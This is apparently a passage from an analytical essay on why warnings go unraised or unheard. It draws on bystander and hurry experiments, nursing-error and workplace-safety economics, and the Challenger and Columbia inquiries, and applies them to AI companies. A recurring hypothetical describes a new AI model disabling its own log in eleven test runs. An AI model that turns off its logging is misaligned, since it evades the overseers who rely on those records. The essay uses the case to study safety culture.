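Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, tested time pressure on 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student prepared a short talk and then walked to the building next door to record it. An assistant told some that they were already late, others to go right over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

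Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some kind of help, counting those who only told someone in the next building about him. So did 45% of those who went straight over and 10% of those who were late. The groups were small, and the 10% was one student out of ten. Still, the pressure was very mild, just a remark by an assistant, with no penalty for arriving late.

Darley and Batson had also asked roughly half of the students to give a talk on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveler stops to help a robbery victim whom two religious men have passed by. The others talked about careers. Of those assigned the parable, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others. With 40 people, the experiment is too small to tell whether that gap is real or due to chance, so it doesn't show that reminding people of their values is useless, as retellings sometimes claim. A company that hires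 people who care about safety may well gain something by it, but the experiment gives a reason to doubt that those people will behave the same way when they are late.

In interviews afterwards, almost all the hurried students who walked past mentioned the man as someone who had possibly needed help, but some said they hadn't seen it that way at the time. Others arrived looking anxious and seemed to have decided not to stop because the experimenter was depending on them. Hurry can therefore keep people from recognizing a problem, or from acting on one they have recognized. An engineer racing to finish a test report may never ask herself what the missing logs mean, or she may understand exactly what they mean and keep going because thirty colleagues are waiting for her results. More time would help in the first case. In the second, it would probably help more if the person she was keeping waiting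 told her that the launch could slip.

Something similar happens in ordinary work under time pressure. Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson studied how 26 nurses at nine hospitals dealt with missing supplies, lost information and other failures, which came up about once an hour. In 93% of cases, the nurse found a quick fix and carried on. In 7% of cases, the nurse also told someone who might be able to remove the cause. The hospitals had a reputation for excellent nursing, but they staffed their wards so tightly that nurses had little time for anything beyond the next patient. The engineer would be doing the same by switching the logging program back on and rerunning the eleven jobs without telling anyone.

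### Why a better team can report more mistakes

Edmondson had come across the problem of unreported mistakes earlier, in a 1996 study of drug errors in eight units at two hospitals. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of the study, investigators detected between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, and the units whose staff rated their nurse managers highest tended to have the most. The correlation between a unit's detected error rate and how well its manager coached the staff was 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match. Edmondson had expected units with good leadership and good working relationships to make fewer errors.

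Edmondson thought it more likely that good managers made staff more willing to admit mistakes than that they caused more mistakes, and she had several reasons. The link between good managers and higher error rates became slightly stronger when she allowed for the severity of patients' illness, so sicker patients didn't explain it. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey answers, observed all eight units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. The units he ranked as more open generally had higher error rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial".

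Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors that investigators knew about only because somebody had volunteered them, but only 0.31 with errors that also turned up in patients' charts. This difference is the strongest evidence, because if well-coached nurses made more mistakes, the two correlations should have been about the same. With eight units, though, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.7 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so both figures are imprecise.

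A made-up example shows how a raw count of reported errors can mislead. Unit A makes 20 errors a month and reports 90% of them, so its manager sees 18. Unit B makes 30 and reports 20%, so its manager sees 6. Unit B looks three times as safe as Unit A but makes 50% more errors. If a new manager in Unit B persuades the staff to report 80% of their errors, and this helps them cut the total to 24, the recorded number rises from 6 to about 19. Anyone who judges the manager by that number will think she has failed.

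The same applies to AI companies. An outsider who sees that one company logged forty safety incidents last year and another logged four can't tell which has the better culture. A regulator who penalized companies by the count would encourage them to log fewer. A second measure that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to speak would help, as the patient charts did for the nurses. A company could have a separate team search a sample of test logs for odd behavior and check how many of those cases staff had already reported. It could also plant a few known faults. If testers report nine out of ten of them, a low count of real incidents suggests that few occurred.

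A high error count isn't proof of a good culture either, since some units may just have made a lot of mistakes. Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors they revealed, and her results don't establish that the open units were safer for patients.

### Voice at work

Edgar Schein and Warren Bennis wrote in 1965 that people need psychological safety before they feel able to change. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, applied the idea to whole teams and measured it in 51 teams at one manufacturing company. Teams whose members felt safe were more likely to ask for help, discuss errors and seek feedback, and teams that did so more also tended to perform better. A team's confidence in its ability had no additional explanatory value once she accounted for safety. She also distinguished psychological safety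 from closeness, because people in a tight-knit group may be reluctant to disagree with each other. This reluctance is one way that staff at a small, close company could come to keep concerns to themselves.

In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, Edmondson says that openness about errors is a feature of small work groups, typically of four to twenty people, rather than an effect of organizational culture, and that it depends a lot on the particular doctors and nurse managers. Units in the same hospital share an owner, a budget and rules, so these can't explain why staff are open about errors in one unit and frightened in another. This fits Westrum's emphasis on leaders, though these leaders rank far below a chief executive. But a study within one or two hospitals can't show how much ownership or funding matters, because those hardly vary there. A new owner might make all the units more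 open, or less.

One study tested the role of group size more directly. Researchers use the word "voice" for speaking up about a problem when nobody requires it and it may be unwelcome. LePine and Van Dyne (1998), in *Predicting voice behavior in work groups*, followed 441 full-time employees in 95 work groups. They recorded each group's size, whether it managed itself, and how its members felt about the group and about themselves. Six months later, they asked colleagues how much each person spoke up. People in smaller groups and in self-managed groups spoke up more. Asking colleagues was a good choice because people may overstate how much they speak up.

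The effect of group size was modest. All of these factors together explained 10% of the differences in voice, so group size alone explained less. The other 90% reflects errors in the ratings and whatever LePine and Van Dyne didn't measure, including the manager. The result is a reason to keep teams small, but the groups studied were part of larger organizations, so it is little help in deciding how big a company should be. A big company can get this benefit by using small teams, as long as concerns raised in a team can reach people outside it.

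Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) asked 40 working MBA students, the same group that Morrison and Milliken cite, why they kept quiet at work. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer and damaging relationships with colleagues and bosses. Others expected punishment, or thought that speaking up would make no difference. People were thus often protecting their reputations and relationships rather than their jobs. A law or policy against retaliation can't do much about that, because it can't stop colleagues from thinking less of someone who speaks up.

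Larger reviews support the link with psychological safety. Frazier and colleagues (2017) combined 136 samples totaling more than 22,000 people and found that those who felt safe shared more information and learned more from each other. Many of the underlying studies asked the same people about safety and behavior at about the same time, which tends to inflate the link because cheerful respondents rate everything highly. Cause can also run the other way, since people who speak up and get a good response feel safer.

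A meta-analysis by Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) found that speaking up and holding back are not exact opposites. Someone can make many suggestions and still keep quiet about their most important concern. Psychological safety was more closely related to whether people withheld concerns, while the belief that they could influence events was more closely related to whether they spoke up. An AI company could therefore make its staff feel safe and still hear little from them if past warnings had changed nothing. In terms of the four stages, failures to hear and act reduce how many concerns people raise next time.

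### From students to staff with shares

Two differences between an AI company and the seizure experiment should make an engineer more likely to speak up than the students were. The students were strangers who would never meet again, and they had a few minutes to decide. An engineer knows her colleagues and has time to sleep on a worrying result, ask a friend on another team and raise it days later. The weaker bystander effect among people who know each other supports this.

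Expertise could make someone more likely to speak up, because she notices problems sooner, or less likely, because she knows which colleague is better qualified to deal with them. Darley and Latané briefly tested the second possibility by telling some students that the other listener was a premedical student who worked in an emergency ward. All five of them reported the seizure anyway. But five is a very small sample, and reporting a seizure takes no medical skill, whereas judging whether a model turned off its log on purpose takes a lot of technical skill.

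The largest difference is in what people stand to lose. The students risked a little embarrassment, while an engineer may own shares whose value depends on the launch. Those shares could encourage her to speak up or to keep quiet. Suppose she has $1 million in stock and her warning would cause a delay that takes 2% off the price, costing her $20,000. If a serious accident would halve the price, she breaks even when her warning cuts the chance of one by four percentage points. If it cuts the chance by less, her shares give her a reason to keep quiet, even though an accident might do enormous harm to people who own no shares. None of the experiments included a financial stake like this, and ordinary workplace surveys rarely do.

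Laboratory results are therefore better evidence that an effect exists than of how large it would be in a company. They show that the presence of others, or being in a hurry, can keep decent people silent even when they have almost nothing at stake, so a company can't assume that well-meaning staff will speak up as long as nobody threatens them. The experiments also stop at the second stage, because the student who left her room found an assistant in the hall who took her seriously at once. An engineer has to find such a person first, and may remember what happened to the last colleague who tried.

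## Company statistics on investor pressure, publicity and safety

American employers have to log workplace injuries, and government inspectors record the violations they find. Economists can't randomly assign companies to patient or impatient investors, but they can use these records to compare thousands of factories and mines whose owners were under different pressures. Unlike the experiments, the records involve real money and real harm. They show how safe a workplace was, but rarely whether staff failed to notice a danger, kept quiet about it or couldn't get anyone to fix it.

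### Missed forecasts and scarce cash

Stock analysts publish forecasts of what a listed company will earn, and investors punish companies that fall short. eBay's share price dropped 22% after the company missed its forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) studied whether this pressure affects workers' safety. They reasoned that companies that barely meet their forecasts have often strained to do so, and compared them with companies that missed or comfortably beat theirs. The sample was 35,350 yearly records from individual sites of 868 firms between 2002 and 2011 (MetroForensics, 2017).

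*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), the two economists' summary of their own study, reports that injury rates were about 12% higher at firms that just met earnings expectations. At these firms, higher injury rates were associated with cuts in discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision, and with more output per employee. The link between just meeting expectations and injuries was weaker in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

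The main weakness is that firms that just meet their forecasts may differ from the others in other ways. Managers who push workers hard might both meet their targets and have more injuries, even if no analysts were watching. But any firm that cut corners and still missed its forecast is in the comparison group, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that firms followed by more analysts have fewer injuries and discuss safety more on their earnings calls, so attention from analysts is not harmful in itself.

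Forecasts test how patient investors are, while *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) comes closer to testing a separate part of the funding horizon, how long the money lasts. It used 43,721 yearly records from sites of 2,251 listed firms between 2002 and 2009, and where possible compared each site with itself in other years. When a firm's debt rose by 22% of its assets, a large but not unusual change, injuries were 5.6% higher the next year. That is less than one extra injury a year at the average site, which had 353 employees and about 15 injuries a year. Debt in one year predicted injuries in the following two years, but injuries didn't predict later debt, so accident costs probably didn't drive the borrowing.

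Cohn and Wardlaw warn that this isn't strong evidence of cause, and they looked at three events that changed firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. These were a 2004 tax break on foreign profits, the 2007–08 credit crisis, which hurt firms whose debts happened to fall due, and swings in the oil price, which affected oil producers' other businesses. The results together imply that a typical large increase in cash flow lowers injuries by 8 to 12%. The oil test covered only 19 exposed firms, but an alternative explanation would have to fit all three events. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety (2023)* similarly reports that safety worsens when a firm breaks the terms of a loan and its lenders gain power over it.

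### When the owners change

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) matched sites of listed companies that private-equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007 with sites of similar size in the same industry that never went through a buyout. Over the four years after the purchase, injuries per employee fell by 11 to 15% relative to the matched sites. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, also found serious violations 22 to 29% less often at the purchased companies, so they weren't just reporting fewer injuries. Cohn and his colleagues had expected injuries to rise, as he told Texas McCombs in *Workplace Injuries Decline After Private Equity Buyouts*, because private-equity firms usually buy companies with a lot of borrowed money and have a reputation for cutting costs.

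Injuries fell less after buyouts with more borrowing, so debt still seems to matter, but something else outweighed its effect. Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners collected more information about operations and planned further ahead. Injuries fell more at companies that many analysts had followed and whose shareholders had traded quickly, and an earlier draft, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2018), found no fall at companies that were already private. Both patterns suggest that relief from stock-market pressure helped, although the first is hard to reconcile with the evidence that analysts make workplaces safer. Cohn and colleagues call any conclusion about short-termism speculative. Buyers may also pick badly run companies that they know how to fix.

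Coal mining is the reverse case. Federal inspectors must visit every underground mine at least four times a year, so economists can track the same mine before and after its owner goes public or sells it to a listed company. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) did this first, and *Production and Externalities* (Chen and Wittry, 2026) examined the same question with a larger sample.

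| Change when a mine's owner is listed | Gilje and Wittry (4,257 mines) | Chen and Wittry (5,332 mines) |
|---|---|---|
| Coal per hour worked | Up 13% | Up 11% |
| Violations unlikely to cause an accident | Up 57% | Up 29% |
| Violations more likely to cause one | No clear change | Up 45% |
| Injuries | No clear change | Up |
| Deaths | Up sharply | Up |

In both papers, newly listed mines dig faster and less safely, but the findings differ on which dangers grow. Gilje and Wittry concluded that listed companies take calculated risks on accidents that are unlikely to happen. Chen and Wittry, who used a different statistical method and grouped the violations differently, found the largest increase in the most threatening violations. The 2021 paper's estimate for deaths is very large, at roughly one extra death per mine every ten years, when the average mine had one every 45 years. But the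 sample contains fewer than 500 deaths, so a few accidents could change that estimate a lot.

Chen and Wittry's explanation is that scattered shareholders can't watch managers closely. The controlling owner's stake typically fell from 60% to just over 30% at listing, and bonuses for output then replaced supervision. Because companies choose when to list, Chen and Wittry also tested this explanation on a change that companies hadn't chosen. In the mid-2010s, California and Norway ordered two large public investors to sell their shares in producers of thermal coal, which power stations burn, but not in producers of the metallurgical coal used for steel. Output and violations then rose only at the thermal producers, which also raised the earnings targets for their managers' bonuses. A slump that hit thermal coal harder could produce a similar pattern, and Gilje and Wittry had found that listing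 made a difference only in years when coal prices fell.

Violations rose less where the company had an independent board or committed long-term shareholders, and where unions or inspectors were strong. A stock listing may therefore affect safety differently from company to company. Anthropic's founders still control the general stockholder vote, so its managers have less to fear from impatient shareholders than the mine managers did. That control also leaves outside shareholders with less power to demand more caution.

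### Publicity about violations

In 2009, OSHA told its regional offices to send local newspapers and trade journals a press release whenever an inspection led to fines above a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. Johnson (2020) used the cutoff as a natural experiment in *Regulation by Shaming*. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a workplace fined $41,000 was much like one fined $39,000, but only the first was likely to appear in the newspaper. Employers didn't know the cutoff, so they couldn't aim below it, though OSHA's own staff could have raised a fine slightly to put it above the cutoff.

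*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that, after a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within about three miles. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections for the same effect. Johnson (2017), a draft of the same paper, estimated 40 or more, so the exact number is less reliable than the direction of the effect. Serious accidents also became rarer. But compliance improved only where unions were strong, probably because workers there could use the news to demand safer conditions. Johnson's 2022 slides add that the effect was larger in places with healthy local newspapers.

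Publicizing safety records can improve safety even when the records are already public. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires mine owners that report to the US stock-market regulator to include their safety records in their financial reports, although anyone could already look these up on a government website. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners don't file such reports. There were 151 disclosing companies, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* gives the results as 11% fewer safety citations, 13% fewer injuries and 0.9% lower productivity. When a company told investors directly about a serious citation, its share price typically fell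 by 1.4 percentage points more than when the news appeared only on the government site.

Companies might have responded to the new rule by underreporting injuries, but citations, which inspectors write, fell almost as much. Timing is a bigger problem, because Congress passed the act three months after an explosion killed 29 miners at West Virginia's Upper Big Branch mine, which a listed company owned. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* finds that accident rates at other mines in the same state are 18 to 80% lower in the second year after a disaster. If the explosion frightened listed owners more than other owners, the comparison would wrongly attribute some of the resulting improvement to disclosure.

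### Publicity about dates

News about violations gives a company a reason to improve safety, but an announced launch date may well have the opposite effect, because it makes delay costly. None of these economists studied launch dates. However, an earnings forecast, like a launch date, is a public target with a deadline, and missing it even slightly can cost a company dearly. Caskey and Ozel's result is therefore an indirect reason to expect announced dates to harm safety.

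The two kinds of publicity can affect the same decision. Suppose, to use invented figures, that fixing the problem behind the engineer's eleven odd runs would delay the launch and cost the company $30 million. Launching without the fix would cost it $200 million if outsiders ever learned that the company had known about the problem. If the chance of that is 10%, the expected cost of launching is $20 million, and a company that cares only about money launches. If a disclosure rule raises the chance to 50%, the expected cost is $100 million, and the company waits. A company could also reduce the cost of delay by not announcing a launch date until testing is finished.

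In both publicity studies, government inspectors had found the violations. Without inspections, a disclosure rule could lead AI companies to log fewer incidents, just as penalizing high counts would.

### Fewer injuries before an explosion

The most serious objection to using injury counts as evidence about AI is that a company can get better at preventing common injuries while its risk of a catastrophe grows. Most injuries at work come from knocks, falls and overexertion.

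In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board urged BP to set up an independent panel, which BP paid for and former secretary of state James Baker led. The panel's main finding, quoted in CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, was that BP had greatly improved its personal injury rates and "mistakenly interpreted" this as a sign that its process safety, meaning its control of dangerous materials and equipment, was acceptable. The panel found serious deficiencies in process safety at all five of BP's American refineries. Its report (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) also warned that after a long period without an accident, staff can become complacent and "forget to be afraid."

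Cohn and Wardlaw note that the Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. The effects of such a decision might not appear in injury statistics for years. Suppose a refinery reduces its minor injuries from 100 a year to 70, while skipped maintenance raises the yearly chance of an explosion from 0.1% to 1%. There is a 95% chance that the refinery goes five years without an explosion, and its record would then show only the drop in injuries.

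The objection is strongest against studies that rely on injuries alone, such as Caskey and Ozel's. Violations are better evidence because an inspector can cite a mine for poor ventilation before anyone dies of it, so the drop in serious violations after buyouts is more reassuring than the drop in injuries. In the coal mines Gilje and Wittry studied, deaths rose without any clear change in injuries, so someone who looked only at injuries would have missed the harm. An AI company could make the same mistake by treating a fall in offensive or false answers as proof that its models had also stopped disabling their logs.

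### From mines and factories to AI companies

Nobody could repeat these studies on frontier AI companies, mainly because there are too few companies and incidents. To detect a 12% difference reliably, a researcher would need more than a thousand incidents in each group. If seven companies each logged 40 a year, collecting enough would take almost nine years, and by then the models would be very different. It would also be hard to tell whether a shortage of money or growth itself had made a company careless, because almost every company in the industry is growing fast. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that fast-growing firms may have more accidents because their staff are new and overworked, and that growth also uses up cash.

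Mining also has an outside authority that defines violations and inspects for them on a fixed schedule. AI companies have no agreed measure of harm. If one company counts every disabled log as an incident and another counts only those that affected a customer, their totals can't be compared.

The direction of these effects is what carries over best to frontier AI projects. Pressure to meet a public target and a shortage of cash both tend to make workplaces less safe, while publicity about violations tends to make them safer. The buyout result is a reason not to judge owners by type, since a heavily indebted private owner can improve safety if it follows what happens on site more closely.

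Even the direction of an effect is less certain for AI companies when it depends on who gets hurt. Miners and factory workers bear the risk themselves, and several of these studies found better safety where workers had the power to object. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) found that injuries fell substantially when American states stopped employers from firing people for whistleblowing or claiming compensation for an injury. AI engineers have a lot of bargaining power because their skills are scarce, but a dangerous model would mostly harm people outside the company. The engineers would have to use that power to protect strangers, possibly lowering the value of their own shares.

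## Accident inquiries into NASA and Boeing

Unlike injury records, an inquiry into a major accident can often show who knew about a danger and what happened to warnings about it, because investigators can summon witnesses, read old memos and ask managers why they didn't pass a warning on. Official inquiries into three NASA accidents and two crashes of a Boeing airliner traced some warnings almost hour by hour.

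### Apollo 1

In 1961 President John F. Kennedy committed the United States to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. On January 27, 1967, fire broke out in an Apollo spacecraft during a rehearsal on the launch pad and killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee. The cabin contained a lot of nylon and Velcro, which burn fiercely in the pressurized pure oxygen that filled it. The hatch opened inward, so the crew couldn't open it against the pressure the fire created.

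NASA had received warnings. In December 1965 the program's director, Samuel Phillips, sent the company building the spacecraft a scathing review of its workmanship and delays. In the fall of 1966, an executive at General Electric, which advised NASA on reliability, wrote that NASA shouldn't take too much comfort from the safe flights of earlier spacecraft that used pure oxygen. Joseph Shea, the manager responsible for the spacecraft, answered that there was enough margin to keep a fire from starting, but that a fire would cause problems if one did start. Although Shea had considered the concern, the cabin stayed mostly unchanged.

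NASA didn't fly a crew in an Apollo spacecraft until 21 months after the fire. In that time, engineers fitted a hatch that opened outward in seconds, replaced most of the flammable material and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the pad. Kennedy's deadline stayed in place, and Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, five months ahead of it. So a fixed public deadline doesn't rule out a long delay for safety, at least when the deadline is almost three years away and Congress is still paying, though this delay came only after three astronauts had died.

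### Challenger's damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Morton Thiokol built the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup, and neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch them.

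President Reagan appointed the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident under William Rogers, a former secretary of state. *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the commission's 1986 report, follows the booster joint from its design to Challenger's last flight.

| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a pressure test, the joint opened slightly instead of closing | Marshall engineers called leaving the design alone "unacceptable"; the basic design stayed |
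| November 1981 | First damage in flight: gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a ring | Did not mention it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| 1982 | The backup ring might not work once the joint had opened | Reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule that required one |
| February 1984 | Two more eroded rings | Calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most, and that a ring would still seal at 0.095 |
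| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, at 53°F, soot got past several main rings | Called the condition undesirable "but acceptable" |
| April 1985 | In a nozzle joint, the main ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches; the backup lost 0.032 | Imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |

In 1984 the margin between the worst expected damage and the damage that a ring could survive was about 5%. A year later, a ring lost almost twice the calculated maximum. Marshall attributed this to a leak test before launch that was too weak to reveal a ring that wasn't sealing, and NASA raised the test pressure. But the test blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, an example of what Perrow described as a safeguard creating a hazard. As the pressure for the nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damaged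 nozzle rings rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%.

Several engineers foresaw the danger. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his vice president in July 1985 that the company could lose a flight and the people on it. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a progress report with the word "HELP!" and complained that only eight to ten engineers were really working on the seals. Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping boosters. When the commission asked whether he had said so at the time, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

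In December someone at Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for a long time. Thiokol's Brian Russell, who was on the team still trying to fix the seals, wrote a letter asking to close the seal problem. He told the commission that he did it "because I was asked to do it". An entry in Marshall's tracking system on December 18 recorded the closure as received from Thiokol, and nobody raised the problem as an open constraint at the flight's readiness review on January 15. Five days before the launch, a second entry listed the problem as closed. Two Marshall managers testified that the entries were mistakes.

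### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of January 27, Thiokol's engineers learned that temperatures at the launch site would fall to around 20°F overnight. The commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* reconstructs what happened next from testimony. On a first call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol described its concerns about the cold. Judson Lovingood of Marshall took this as a recommendation to delay and suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who ran the whole shuttle program from Houston. Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, was on the same call but thought Thiokol was only raising questions, and he didn't alert Aldrich.

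A longer call began at 8:45 p.m. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it.

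Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot from the cold flight, and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint again. Both stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading anyone. A senior vice president, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers, and Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

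Boisjoly said that Thiokol normally had to prove a launch was safe, but in this meeting it had to prove the launch was unsafe. Lund, who had changed his vote, said much the same: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Lund had a reason to look for an excuse, and Hardy remembered the call as an ordinary technical discussion in which anyone could speak. But the data hadn't changed during those thirty minutes, which fits Lund's account.

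The burden of proof matters most when neither side can prove its case, because whichever side bears the burden loses. If a cold joint has a one-in-five chance of failing, engineers can't show that it will fail, because it probably won't, and managers can't show that it will hold. The engineer with the eleven odd runs would lose in the same way if her manager asked her to prove that the model would turn off its log in a customer's system. If the company instead had to explain every disabled log before a launch, it would delay the launch until it could.

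Thiokol had better evidence than it presented. During the call, someone pointed out that soot had also gotten past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so temperature didn't seem to explain the damage. That comparison used only the flights with damage. When the commission counted every flight, it found heat damage to the joints in question on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times. The stronger leak test could explain some of that pattern, since all four cold flights came after it was introduced in those joints. But among the 15 flights with the stronger test, all four cold ones had damage, compared with two of the eleven warmer ones. The O-ring temperature forecast for the launch was far below that of any of these flights.

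At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich to say that rough seas might stop ships from recovering the boosters. They didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that he considered the O-ring issue a matter for his own level and already resolved. Aldrich and three other senior officials, including the launch director, told the commission that they had known nothing about Thiokol's objections.

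Commercial pressure, rather than a shortage of cash, probably played a part. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation "to accommodate a major customer". Boisjoly had warned in 1985 that NASA might give the contract to a competitor if Thiokol didn't solve the seal problem. The threat of losing NASA's business thus gave Thiokol a reason to fix the joint that summer, but also to approve the launch the following January.

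### One in 100, or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman examined estimates within NASA of the chance that a flight would end in disaster. Working engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000, which would mean NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. Feynman noted that about 1 in 25 of all earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, and thought that even great care was unlikely to reduce the rate to 1 in 1,000.

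The shuttle's record before Challenger couldn't show whether the engineers or the managers were right about the risk. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, the chance of 24 flights in a row without a loss was 79%, almost as high as at the managers' estimate. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or 1 in 68. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million.

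Feynman was most critical of how managers used the damage as evidence of a safety margin. Gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius, and tests suggested that a ring would fail only if the erosion reached a full radius, so managers spoke of a safety factor of three. He compared this to a bridge in which a beam has cracked a third of the way through under a normal load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because the design didn't allow for any crack. Until engineers understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, they couldn't rule out that the next case would be three times worse.

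### Bad communication, or normal work?

The commission saw the launch mainly as a failure of communication. It found that Marshall tended to keep serious problems to itself, and judged it highly unlikely that top officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. In terms of the four stages, the engineers noticed the problem and raised it, but top officials never heard them.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years with the same records and came to a different view in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She had expected to find managers breaking rules under pressure, but mostly found people following them. Her term "normalization of deviance" describes a sequence that NASA and Thiokol went through repeatedly. Engineers saw a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, studied it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The shuttle then flew, and its safe return became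 part of the case for accepting slightly worse damage next time. Nobody decided to lower the standard, and each decision looked reasonable to the people who had made the previous one.

Vaughan also coined the term "structural secrecy", and Aldrich's testimony gives many examples of information that never reached him although nobody was hiding it. Once Marshall had classified O-ring erosion as not an anomaly, Aldrich no longer received anomaly reports about it. Marshall also ordered new casings to test the joints, but it settled that budget directly with headquarters, so Aldrich never saw the request, from which he would have learned that something was wrong.

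The commission's evidence partly supports her. It acknowledged that NASA had formally followed its review procedure, and Mulloy pointed out that no launch rule mentioned joint temperature. But one written rule required launch constraints to be reported up to Aldrich's level, and the O-ring constraint never was. The claim that people followed the rules is therefore truer of the night before the launch than of the preceding six months.

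The House Committee on Science and Technology, which reviewed the commission's work later in 1986, held that the underlying problem was poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and Thiokol over several years, rather than poor communication. In August 1985, managers from Marshall and Thiokol had briefed NASA headquarters on every known case of O-ring damage and recommended flying on while they worked on a fix. Some top officials therefore knew about the damage, but they had not heard about the argument over the cold.

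These accounts call for different remedies. If warnings weren't reaching the people who made the decision, a direct line from Boisjoly to the launch director would probably have saved the crew. But if people had come to see damaged seals as normal, they would only have used a direct line in 1984 to report that the risk was acceptable. Changing that judgment would have taken someone who hadn't got used to the damage and had the power to stop flights. An AI company could easily get used to a problem in the same way. If the previous model turned off its log in three runs out of two hundred and customers never complained, eleven such runs with the new model may look like a slightly worse version of a familiar problem.

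### Columbia

Seventeen years later, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia. On January 16, 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle's left wing and made a hole. As Columbia returned to Earth on February 1, hot air entered through the hole, and all seven people aboard died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blames NASA's organization as much as the foam.

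Foam had come off on many earlier flights, including one three months before. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing Columbia's mission, had attended the review that cleared the shuttle to fly after that strike. While Columbia was in orbit, she wrote that the reasoning for that clearance "was lousy then and still is". According to the board, she was asking about the foam mostly because it might affect the next launch.

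Engineers spotted the strike on film the day after the launch, but no camera had a clear view of where it hit. One camera was out of focus because its lens had been badly maintained. The engineers asked a manager to get pictures of the wing from the military, and other engineers made two more requests. Ham looked for an official requirement behind the requests, found none and stopped the effort. The group studying the damage had never received the formal status that would have put it under the program's procedures, so no senior manager was responsible for it. Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the clearance to know how good the military's images were. This is one of the few cases in these inquiries where government secrecy did direct harm.

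The engineers couldn't get pictures of the wing without first showing that it was damaged, which they needed the pictures to do. The board saw this as another reversal of the burden of proof. Instead of pictures, the engineers had a computer model whose makers had tested it on pieces of debris at least 400 times smaller than the one that hit the wing. Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield, drafted an email calling the refusal to seek images close to irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but didn't send it. The board listed the three requests for images and at least eight other events as missed opportunities to discover the damage.

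Pictures might not have saved the crew. The board thought NASA could perhaps have launched another shuttle in time, but only by rushing its preparation and risking a second crew.

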